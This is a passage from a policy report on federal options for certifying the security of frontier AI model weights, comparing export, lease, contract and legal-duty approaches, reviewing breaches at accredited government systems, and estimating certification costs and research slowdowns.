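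A new export benefit could be better targeted. For example, a lab with a certified site might receive standing permission to let screened foreign employees work on covered models and to serve customers in allied countries. June's shutdown showed how valuable that permission could be. The Commerce Department already controls exports, so it might be able to grant the permission without a new statute, although HSF Kramer cites a Politico report that the June restrictions may have been illegal. Congress could settle the legal question and make the permission harder for a later administration to cancel.

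### Federal land

The day after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). One of the order's aims was to keep adversaries from accessing powerful future systems. The Defense and Energy Departments would lease federal sites to developers for large AI data centers. In return, according to the American Public Power Association, the developers would pay the full cost of the infrastructure, buy enough new clean energy to match their needs, and strengthen lab security.

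A lease is useful for weight security because it covers the building where a company trains its models, even if no agency ever uses them. The landlord can also require sealed walls and shielded rooms before construction starts, when they are cheapest to add. But unless the lease also restricted where copies could go, a tenant could train a model in a well-protected hall and then copy its weights to an ordinary data center.

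President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, according to Counsel Stack. The White House objected to the climate and diversity conditions attached to the sites. The new order focuses on faster permits and financial support for data centers, and keeps federal land available for them. The Energy Department then selected four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The department could still write security terms into each lease.

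Both of Biden's schemes ended within about six months, before either could change how companies store weights. Companies will hesitate to spend years hardening a site for a reward that the next president can withdraw by signing an order.

### What the law has required so far

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to tell the government who possessed its weights and how the weights were protected. The order set no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately reporting poor security. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information for national defense. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

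California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works in a similar way. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish, and then follow, a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company that earns billions. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

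Several federal proposals would go further on AI safety in general. In 2026, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Congressional Research Service describes it as outlining transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing of frontier models. That testing wouldn't necessarily include site inspections, and the draft could change considerably before a vote.

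The FRONTIER Act is another House proposal. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and add language on AI containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A containment rule would keep models inside their permitted environment, but it wouldn't necessarily require a company to vet its staff or control who holds the encryption keys.

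### The companies' own proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for binding federal oversight in June 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the main requirements of SB 53 and similar state laws into a national framework and override the state versions. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

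OpenAI also proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the frontier safety requirements, including their own safety frameworks, and to examine their internal controls and governance. If Congress copied SB 53's rule that the framework must cover weight security, the audits would cover it too. But the auditor would mainly check whether a company kept its own promises. Two labs could therefore both pass even if one had promised to stop foreign intelligence services and the other only ordinary criminals.

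Anthropic proposes a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Khan, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed testing. That is a much stronger power than OpenAI would give CAISI, but it comes too late to protect weights during training.

### How the options compare

The table includes contract conditions such as those Congress asked for in Section 1513. Most entries describe how a method would work if officials used it for weight security.

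| Method | Whom it binds | What happens if a company refuses | Legal authority | Competitors who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Companies that sign, and only morally | Bad publicity | None needed | Save the cost |
| Voluntary federal review | Developers that opt in | Officially nothing, though export controls or lost sales are possible | An executive order is enough | Avoid the wait but may not learn the criteria |
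| Export permission | Companies with foreign sites, customers or staff | Separate license applications, or no access abroad | Existing export law, with some dispute over its reach | Unaffected at home, slower abroad |
| Federal lease | Tenants, at that site | The company builds elsewhere | Existing powers to lease land | Little affected if private land is available |
| Government contract | Suppliers, and their own suppliers if the terms extend to them | Lost sales | Purchasing law, including Section 1513 | Lose federal business but keep their costs down |
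| Legal duty | Every developer above a threshold | Fines, or an order to stop using a site | A new act of Congress | Only foreign developers and those below the threshold can stay out |

If certification were voluntary, labs could seek it immediately, and officials could correct a bad requirement before it did much damage. Large customers such as banks might also start asking for it, which would put pressure on labs without it. However, the first companies to apply would probably be those that already had good security. Customers would learn something useful about those companies, but security at the weakest labs would not improve much.

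Export permission probably gives officials the most influence of any benefit, since every leading American lab has foreign customers or employees. It is also the easiest to abuse. If a department can threaten to cut off a company's foreign users within 90 minutes, the company may agree to demands unrelated to security.

### Why companies may spend too little

The main argument for a legal duty starts from Nevo's point that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. Economists call the rest an externality. As a hypothetical example, suppose a security upgrade costs $300 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion through cyberattacks and a stronger foreign military. The upgrade would save the company an expected $100 million a year, which is less than its price,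 even though it would save everyone else an expected $1 billion.

The upgrade saves the company an average of 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year, which is less than the upgrade costs. It saves society as a whole 0.05 × $22 billion, or $1.1 billion a year, almost four times its cost. The company would buy the upgrade voluntarily only if it expected to lose more than $6 billion from a theft.

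A lab that earns tens of billions of dollars from one model might well lose that much if the weights were stolen. The externality argument is therefore weak for cheap, effective measures such as two-person approval for moving weights, which a sensible company should want anyway. It is stronger for shielded buildings and custom chips, which cost far more and mostly benefit other people.

Competition makes the problem worse. If two labs have equally capable models and only one secures its weights well, a foreign intelligence service can target the other, so the careful lab's spending does the public little good. Security Boulevard (2026) argues that voluntary standards push AI companies toward the least restrictive rules available, and that companies have complied inconsistently with past pledges. A requirement that covered both labs would remove the cost advantage of weak security and leave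 the intelligence service without an easy alternative target.

That reasoning applies only within the United States, because American law can't make a foreign developer guard its weights. The public benefit of a security rule therefore depends on how far the protected model is ahead of models that anyone can get.

Congress could instead make companies pay for harm done with models stolen from them. Each lab would then be free to choose its own defenses. OpenAI's plan already includes liability for severe harms. But a victim would have to show that the attacker used a particular stolen model, which a foreign intelligence service would try hard to hide. The damage could also exceed everything the company owned. Liability would work better alongside a security duty than in place of one.

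### Regulatory capture

A legal duty to certify might serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. For weight security, that party is a frontier lab, because few outsiders know how to protect a cluster of AI chips. The largest labs could favor requirements they already meet and a newcomer would struggle to afford.

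OpenAI's plan promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups, but Khan notes that its audits and evaluations would still be a barrier for a startup that reaches the frontier. A security rule would be one too, and probably a larger one if it required new buildings. Congress could reduce the burden by letting small developers rent space in a certified data center. It could also require the agency to publish proposed rules and answer comments, as agencies normally do, so that smaller companies could object before a rule took effect.

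Voluntary programs are open to capture too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the White House's voluntary framework and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that a handful of large companies know the standards while their competitors have to guess. An ordinary public rulemaking would at least have let those competitors read the draft.

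### How much must stay secret?

Tillipman accepts that the government has to keep parts of its cyber tests confidential, since developers could train a model to pass a published test. But Tillipman objects to also hiding the standard, the reasons for a decision and any way to challenge it. The Cato Institute adds that a secret testing regime fails at its most basic task, building public trust, and could become as prescriptive as licensing.

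Certifying weight security requires less secrecy than running a cyber test. The federal control catalog has been public for years, and a spy who knows that access to weights requires two-person approval still has to get around that control. Officials would have to protect the inspection reports, some details of shielding and any intelligence about current attacks, but they could publish nearly everything else. Tillipman suggests a similar division for model testing, in which CAISI would publish common methods, accredited outside assessors would run tests, and the NSA would supply threat details in a confidential annex.

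### Can a legal duty keep up?

The objection about flexibility is that a law written for today's data centers could soon require the wrong things. Khan points out that an agency normally has to consult the public and justify each change before it can rewrite binding rules. A voluntary standard can change as soon as its authors agree. If Congress had banned liquid cooling pipes in a security law a few years ago, for instance, the law would now block the design that best suits a sealed room.

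Congress has avoided this problem before by specifying results instead of equipment. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, sites holding more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security, which sorted the riskiest sites into tiers. Each of those sites wrote its own security plan, and inspectors checked it against 18 performance standards. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan solely because it lacked a particular measure. A law for AI could follow the same steps, with training compute or the NSA's designation in place of the chemical amounts.

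A legal requirement can also lapse if its statute has an expiry date. The chemical program's authority expired in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it, and inspections stopped.

Nuclear regulation is closer to RAND's security levels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a power plant must defeat, keeps the details from the public, and regularly stages mock attacks. The plant's operator chooses how to meet the standard. An AI law could similarly require a lab to withstand the attackers that SL3 or SL4 is meant to stop, and let the lab replace an old defense with a better one without waiting for a new rule.

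But the commission doesn't require operators to defend their plants against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that is the government's job. A law requiring SL4 or SL5 would give AI companies much of the responsibility that nuclear operators are spared. There is some reason to treat the two industries differently, since foreign intelligence services routinely try to steal from private companies, while an attack on a nuclear plant would be close to an act of war. Defense contractors already have to guard some data against state hackers, but they can include the cost in what they charge the government. Without public money, requiring AI companies to stop criminals and disloyal employees would be much easier to justify than requiring them to stop the world's best-funded spies.

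## Have accredited systems kept out spies and disloyal insiders?

Since 2012, spies and insiders have taken enormous amounts of material from systems that federal officials had approved, including at the CIA and the NSA. This record offers little reassurance that accreditation makes a site harder to steal from, as any plan to certify AI sites assumes. Investigators have since explained how most of these thefts happened, and those details matter more for model weights than the number of thefts.

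### Controls that nobody required

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The news organization ProPublica reports that the hackers entered Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, a service FedRAMP had authorized.

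The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials, and they used it to forge their own. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open government mailboxes too. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key but still didn't know when the board published its report.

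The stolen emails were inside the authorization boundary. The key belonged to a separate consumer system, which an assessor could easily have left out, since nobody knew the key worked on government accounts. Senator Ron Wyden (2023), an Oregon Democrat, asked why the audits required for FedRAMP hadn't caught Microsoft's mistakes. The board's findings suggest this was partly because federal rules didn't consistently require sound key management. Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a database of many of the credentials it issued, so it could spot forgeries. FedRAMP had authorized services from all four companies, so accreditation doesn't explain the difference.

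An AI lab's accreditation should cover every system whose keys can unlock the weights, however old or unimportant the system looks. Detailed logs are just as important. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it had paid Microsoft extra for such logs and written its own alarm. No customer watches a lab's training cluster, so the lab would have to detect a theft itself.

The CIA's loss is stronger evidence against accreditation, because the theft happened entirely inside an approved system. In spring 2016 an employee copied hacking tools from DevLAN, a network where the agency's engineers wrote software. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) acknowledges that DevLAN "had been certified and accredited" and met every agency requirement. But the CIA did not monitor what users did there or effectively control removable drives, and users shared administrator passwords.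 The agency learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. It could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

DevLAN probably resembled an AI research cluster more than a typical government network. Its engineers wanted to share work and move fast, and the task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. More encouragingly, the task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. Model weights are about that size. But if the total loss really was close to 34 terabytes, size alone won't stop an insider from copying weights onto a drive.

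### A poisoned update

In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. Thousands of customers installed it, including several federal agencies. Agencies need authorizations to operate their networks, so the hackers were entering accredited systems. But they tampered with the software at the supplier, outside the systems the agencies had accredited.

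In some networks the hackers then stole keys from servers running Microsoft's login software and forged credentials, much as the Chinese group did three years later. According to Wyden, Microsoft had known since 2017 that a thief could take such keys without being noticed, and by default its software didn't warn administrators when someone took one. The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to study the SolarWinds attack first, but the Department of Homeland Security assigned it a different incident. Wyden argues that a review would probably have exposed Microsoft's poor handling of keys in time to prevent the 2023 theft.

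SolarWinds had signed the infected update with its genuine certificate, so the update would have met the SL5 draft's requirement that all code in a weight enclave be signed. The draft also requires testing suited to state attackers, which might have caught the malicious code, though the code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation to avoid notice. The isolated network would have helped more, because the code needed instructions from the hackers' servers, which it couldn't have reached from a network with no outside connection.

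### Insiders who had passed the checks

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances and worked in places approved for that material. They were computer specialists whose jobs required access to the machines but not to most of the intelligence on them.

Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The House Intelligence Committee found that he also searched the network drives of people involved in hiring for a job he wanted.

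The NSA responded with 40 security initiatives and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. The Inspector General then examined seven initiatives on privileged access, the broad powers that system administrators hold. Two were effective, two were partly in place and three were not effective. Before the leak, the NSA hadn't known how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. A separate list, of staff allowed to move data on removable drives, had become corrupted. The agency made these staff reapply for permission, but the number of approvals kept rising. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

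The NSA replied that no plan can eliminate insider risk and that its layered defenses had reduced it significantly. The auditors agreed that the risk can't be eliminated and that the agency had reduced some of it. But two-person access to data halls, which the SL5 draft also requires, was among the measures only partly in place. If the NSA couldn't fully implement it in three years, an AI lab may struggle too. The NSA had also reported some work as complete when it was only partly done, which is a good reason not to rely on a lab's own certification.

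Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret material on the chat platform Discord from about February 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes night shifts when a crew of three were sometimes the only people in the facility. The crew's main duties were to check the heating and cooling and answer the phones. Crew members could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

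On four occasions, colleagues caught Teixeira looking at or discussing intelligence he didn't need. Supervisors wrote memos and told him to stop, but they didn't give security officials a full account. Some colleagues feared those officials might "overreact". Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information, but nobody passed it on to the unit. Inspectors rated one of the unit's oversight programs "in compliance", though many members hadn't finished the training.

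A data hall also needs people to look after the cooling at night. They don't need to read the weights, and encryption handled by the chips would prevent them from doing so. A two-person rule would stop them from working alone. But the rule depends on people reporting their partners, and Teixeira's unit shows how easily colleagues can notice a problem and not report it.

### Approval without the evidence

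A more recent failure involves no known theft. In March 2026, ProPublica revealed that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for highly sensitive unclassified data, despite serious doubts among its own reviewers. Since 2020, they had been asking for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. FedRAMP still didn't have the diagrams in 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, so it ended the review. Microsoft and the Justice Department, which already used the service, objected. A new team examined the service in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

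FedRAMP approved it anyway in December 2024, mainly because several agencies already depended on the service. The approval came with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

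In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had helped maintain the service. Microsoft's written security plan hadn't mentioned them. The company says it told department officials about them before 2020, and it has since stopped using engineers in China to maintain government systems.

The same thing could happen with an AI site. If the military comes to rely on a model before anyone inspects the cluster that produced it, an official who finds a serious weakness will be under pressure to sign anyway. Inspecting first would be slower, but the official could then realistically refuse.

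### What a list of failures can't prove

These are some of the best-known failures of the past fifteen years, so they are weak evidence of how often accredited systems fail. Agencies rarely announce that they stopped a spy. If accredited systems faced 1,000 serious attempts in a decade and stopped 99% of them, the public might learn of ten thefts. It would learn of the same number if there had been only 20 attempts and half had succeeded.

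Failures can stay secret too. The New York Times obtained the NSA audit through a freedom of information request, the technology site Motherboard reported. The CIA excerpt became public because it was introduced as evidence in a court case, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The CIA task force also admitted that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known about the theft. The public record could therefore undercount both thefts and successful defenses.

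Researchers also have no good comparison group of similar systems without an authorization, because federal systems generally need one. Accredited systems hold the secrets that spies want most, so they could suffer more thefts than a typical company's network and still be much safer than they would have been without accreditation.

Comparisons between systems with the same accreditation status are more useful. On DevLAN, the better-protected folder probably wasn't stolen, while less protected material on the same accredited network was. Among accredited cloud companies, Google and Amazon had defenses against forged credentials that Microsoft lacked. Both comparisons suggest that particular controls matter. They don't show whether accreditation makes a company more likely to adopt those controls, which is what officials would most want to know before requiring AI labs to be accredited.

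### Attacking the site to test it

The main alternative to checking a list of controls is to have skilled people try to steal something. Nevo proposes one version, quarterly attacks by government teams. Similar exercises might have exposed several of the weaknesses in these cases. The last column in this table is a judgment made in hindsight.

| Case | A possible test | Would it have exposed the weakness? |
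|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | Give testers an old consumer signing key and see what it opens | Probably, if they tried it on government accounts |
| SolarWinds | Slip harmless altered code into a supplier's update | Perhaps, if the supplier cooperated |
| CIA tools | Ask an engineer to copy a large folder to a drive | Almost certainly |
| Snowden | Ask an administrator to collect files unrelated to the job | Very likely |
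| Teixeira | Ask a night-shift worker to print secret reports | Yes for the printing, less clearly for the failure to report |

The Department of Energy has staged mock attacks for decades at sites that hold material for nuclear weapons, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. A secret document called the design basis threat specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and the help they might get from insiders. A trained team plays those attackers against the site's guards, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition.

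RAND's security levels could serve as a starting point for a similar document on AI. But while a raid on a nuclear site might be over within an hour, an SL4 operation could last a year, far longer than any exercise. Testers could skip the slow parts, and avoid having to bribe a real employee, by starting with a stolen badge, a staff password or control of one server.

Guards at a nuclear site may still catch thieves who are carrying stolen material to the fence, but a lab can't recover weights that have already gone out over a network. The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data could give the lab weeks or months to react. An exercise that measured how long the lab takes to notice a transfer would be much more informative than confirmation that the cap exists.

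People can also cheat on mock attacks. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before an exercise. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. An important camera was broken, and the guards were used to false alarms. A site that performs well in an exercise may be much weaker on an ordinary night, so at least some tests should be unannounced.

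### What would a passed test show?

A certificate based on such tests could state that a particular team, with a given starting position and amount of time, failed to remove a dummy weight file, and how quickly the lab detected the attempt. This would be more concrete than certifying that the lab has implemented several hundred controls.

However, these exercises can prove that a site has a hole but not that it is secure, because testers who fail to get the file out may have been unlucky. If a team has a 30% chance of success in each of four independent exercises a year, the site will still pass all four about 24% of the time. Five years of passes would be far stronger evidence if nothing changed, but a lab replaces its software and hardware too often for old results to be strong evidence of its current security.

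No exercise can fully imitate an SL5 attacker, since no test team will have that attacker's staff, budget and years to prepare. Safety rules also forbid some methods, such as threatening an employee's family. And testers who find one way in may not look for others, so a lab could fix that route and leave several more open. A certificate should therefore list what the testers weren't allowed to try, and expire after a fixed period or a major change to the site.

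### The case for keeping accreditation

Defenders of accreditation can accept most of these criticisms. They argue that it sets a minimum standard, makes organizations take inventory of what they have, and makes a named person responsible for the decision to approve a system, but that it was never supposed to guarantee security.

The first argument holds up fairly well. After the email theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that NIST add better protection for login systems to the control catalog, and that FedRAMP re-examine older authorizations and hold special reviews in especially serious cases. It didn't recommend scrapping FedRAMP. Officials can raise a minimum standard this way after each failure, and the new rule then applies to companies that haven't been attacked yet. However, somebody usually has to suffer a theft before the standard is raised.

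The inventory may be the most useful part for model weights. A simulated attack on a weight enclave won't necessarily reveal a forgotten copy on a research server, but a thorough list of copies should. The NSA's missing lists illustrate the risk of not keeping one. In the GCC High review, one of FedRAMP's reviewers said that each time the team managed to see inside part of the system, it "uncovered an issue". The review was good at finding gaps in what Microsoft could document, but it failed when officials had to act on them.

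The record on accountability is mixed. Someone had accredited DevLAN, but the CIA task force concluded that "no one was accountable" for it because no single officer had the power to keep all of the agency's systems secure. Penalties sometimes follow a failure. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people after the Teixeira leak, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker*. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about whether the company's cloud met FedRAMP's standards. She has pleaded not guilty.

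But signing an approval can also give an official a reason to defend a bad decision. The Justice Department's technology chief had approved GCC High for the department years before FedRAMP did. ProPublica points out that if FedRAMP had refused to approve GCC High, she would have taken the blame for a serious hack, and she pressed FedRAMP to finish its review. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.) An official who approves an AI site could face the same temptation, especially if their agency is waiting to use the model. It would be safer to give the decision, the test results and the power to close the site to someone outside the agency.

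## What would certification cost in money, time and research speed?

A frontier developer could easily afford the paperwork for a federal certificate. In a government survey of cloud providers, even the most expensive FedRAMP authorization cost less than $4 million. Secure buildings and suitable chips cost far more. Slower research could cost the developer even more, but no one has published measurements of that.

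### The price of a certificate

The best cost figures for FedRAMP come from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO asked 13 cloud providers what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million.

The providers counted different costs, though. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own staff and contractors, and only three included the cost of upgrading their systems to meet the requirements. One reported $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small business that counted all of these costs reported $3 million. Agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 on each service they sponsored.

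The price of the highest class, Class D (formerly the High level), is unclear because GAO didn't separate costs by level, and only 17% of the authorizations that large agencies were using in 2023 were at that level. It is also hard to tell whether the reforms of 2025 and 2026 have lowered prices. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* reports that FedRAMP has decided not to collect or publish what assessors and advisers charge.

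The Defense Department has published its own estimates for CMMC.

| CMMC level | Smaller company | Larger company | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, with an outside assessor | About $105,000 every three years | About $118,000 every three years | Preparation, the assessment and yearly statements of compliance |
| Level 3, engineering work | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year | Meeting the 24 extra requirements, but not the assessment |

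The Level 2 figures leave out the cost of the security measures, because contractors were already supposed to have them. The Level 3 figures are a better guide for AI developers, since they include the cost of defending a network against advanced attackers. But they are for an ordinary company network, and a cluster with tens of thousands of AI chips would probably cost much more to protect.

### The price of a building

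There seems to be no reliable public price per square foot for building a SCIF, and a price for offices wouldn't apply to a data hall anyway. A rough calculation suggests that secure construction is a small part of the total cost. If SCIF-grade construction adds $1,000 per square foot, and a 100-megawatt hall with 800 racks takes up 40,000 square feet, the extra construction would cost $40 million. At about $3 million a rack, the AI hardware would cost $2.4 billion. Even if the extra construction cost five times as much, it would add only about 8% to the hardware cost. Shielded racks, armed guards and spare cooling equipment would cost extra.

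Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities has no breakdown. At the same price per rack, a one-gigawatt site would need $24 billion of AI hardware even without special security. Much of Nevo's figure may therefore be the price of an ordinary frontier data center, which a developer would pay for anyway. To judge a certification rule, officials need to know how much the security adds to the cost, and a small pilot site could give them a first estimate.

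### How long does FedRAMP take?

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced that the time for an authorization had fallen from more than a year on average to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) described nearly the same figure more narrowly, as the typical time to review services that an agency had already authorized. The company's preparation, its search for a sponsor and the outside assessment all come before those five weeks.

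The assessment alone can take longer than the review. *2026 FedRAMP Assessment*, by the assessment firm Lazarus Alliance, reports a median of 42 working days from the start of an assessment to the draft report, based on only 12 of the firm's own cases. In 11 of them, the assessors had to ask for more evidence at least once.

The newer route, 20x, has been quick for simple services. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that its pilot at the lowest level produced an authorization in under two months. Class C takes longer because applicants must supply at least six months of past security measurements, according to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*.

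Class D is the closest match for model weights, but Will reported that no product had earned it through 20x by early November 2026. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D certification through 20x late in the year and open it formally in early 2027. Until then, nobody can say how much time the reforms save at the highest class.

### CMMC took nearly six years to reach contracts

CMMC is the closest precedent for a new federal security certificate. The Defense Department announced it in 2019 because it no longer wanted to rely on contractors' own statements about their security. That December, Congress ordered a consistent cybersecurity framework for defense suppliers.

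The Department of Defense issued an interim rule in September 2020, received about 750 comments and began an internal review the following March, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). It announced a revised program in November 2021 and published the final version in October 2024. A second rule, issued in September 2025, let officials write the requirements into contracts. The first phase, based on self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025.

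Outside assessments, the second phase, were due to begin in November 2026, with full compliance required by November 10, 2028, according to Faegre Drinker's *Final Rule Amends Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement to Implement CMMC Program* (2025). Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* notes that contractors had already spent years preparing for certification when the department suspended that phase on July 13, 2026. An AI developer might reasonably hesitate to build a shielded data hall for a requirement that officials could suspend four months before it takes effect.

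AI chips and models change much faster than this. Nvidia has introduced a new data center chip design about every two years: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Leading developers now release major models every few months. The table assumes one new chip design every 24 months and one major model per developer every six months.

| Process | Months | New chip designs | New models from one developer |
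|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC, from the law to the first contract requirements | 71 | 3 | 12 |
| CMMC, from the law to the planned full rollout | 107 | 4 or 5 | 18 |
| FedRAMP 20x, from its announcement to the first Class A certificate | 17 | Fewer than 1 | 3 |

CMMC requirements took nearly six years to get from law to contracts. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-2, its best public model when the law passed, to selling GPT-5. If the AI security rules that Congress ordered in December 2025 take as long, they will first appear in contracts in November 2031.

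A scheme for frontier developers could roll out faster, because it might need to cover only about five companies. The Department of Defense estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment at Level 2, and expected assessors to complete only 135 in the first year. Having fewer companies to assess would not necessarily shorten the years of drafting, comments and revisions before the rollout.

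FedRAMP 20x was quicker partly because officials were changing an existing program. Adding model-weight security to a program that already has assessors and rules would probably be years faster than starting a new one.

### What would slow researchers down?

The controls in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would slow research in at least four ways. First, they ban interactive coding near the weights, so staff must test and sign every change before running it. The slowdown depends on how much of a lab's work needs direct access to the weights. Suppose such work takes four times as long under the ban. A lab would then get about 13% less done in the same time if this work makes up 5% of its research, and 37.5% less if it makes up 20%.

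Carrying data between sites on encrypted drives is slow too. A hall that sits idle for six hours a day until a courier arrives loses a quarter of its computing time. If the hall has $2.4 billion of hardware that the company writes off over four years, the lost time is worth $150 million a year, several times the guess for the secure walls. The sites could keep working with slightly outdated weights in the meantime, but the model might not learn as well.

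Vetting delays new employees' access to protected weights. In early 2025, the government took roughly eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance. A researcher who waits that long and stays at a lab for three years can't work on protected weights for 22% of their time there. A private check could be faster, and the SL5 Task Force would allow provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards. New employees could also start on less sensitive work.

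The fourth effect is a smaller pool of researchers. Roughly 70% of leading researchers were born or educated abroad, but a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that, because some of them are now US citizens and others are Americans who studied elsewhere. Even a rule that excluded a third of candidates could deprive a lab of some of its best people, and talented researchers who expected trouble might not apply.

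These figures are illustrations, because nobody has published a comparison of research at an AI lab before and after it adopted such controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk is an assertion, as is Nevo's claim that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. Nevo's claim is plausible when the government pays for the work and tests it at a separate site, but less so if a lab has to take its own chip and software engineers off other projects.

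The closest measured evidence is about software purchases. In June 2026, GAO reported that officials at 11 of 15 agencies had abandoned or significantly delayed purchases because a vendor couldn't or wouldn't go through FedRAMP. This shows that accreditation can keep products from customers, but not how much it would slow model development.

A pilot site could provide better evidence by having two similar teams attempt the same experiments, one inside a weight enclave and the other on an ordinary cluster. Even a few weeks of this would show which rules slow research the most.

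### Who gains from expensive rules?

Certification usually favors large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on company size. The Defense Department's estimate for an outside CMMC assessment is only about 12% higher for a larger company than for a smaller one. A $3 million authorization would equal 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 30% for one with $10 million.

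Officials at the Interior Department told GAO that small companies generally lacked the resources for FedRAMP. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was buying from a certified vendor when the vendor gave up its certification because maintaining it cost too much. Certified companies may soon have to pay again, since FedRAMP plans to end existing authorizations under the older Rev5 route by December 31, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. A company with a permanent compliance team can handle a second certification much more easily than a startup can.

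Incumbents also benefit when agencies already depend on their products, as Microsoft did with GCC High. A newcomer with the same gaps in its documentation would have had much less leverage.

One remedy is to let small companies build on a larger provider's accreditation. FSCAC, the government's advisory committee on secure cloud services, discussed this in a draft memo. A small provider would inherit the security controls of a certified cloud, and assessors would check only what was unique to its own service. An AI startup could similarly rent a certified data hall. But the obvious providers are Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also develop AI models. The startup would have to trust a competitor with its weights, and the competitor could decide how much space to offer and at what price.

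Certification would harm competition less if the rules applied only to frontier models, because a startup with a modest model would not need a certificate. A startup that trained a frontier model would already be spending heavily, and $20 million of security work would add 4% to a $500 million training budget. A requirement to own a shielded building would be a much bigger obstacle.

### Could a lab switch on SL5 in six months?

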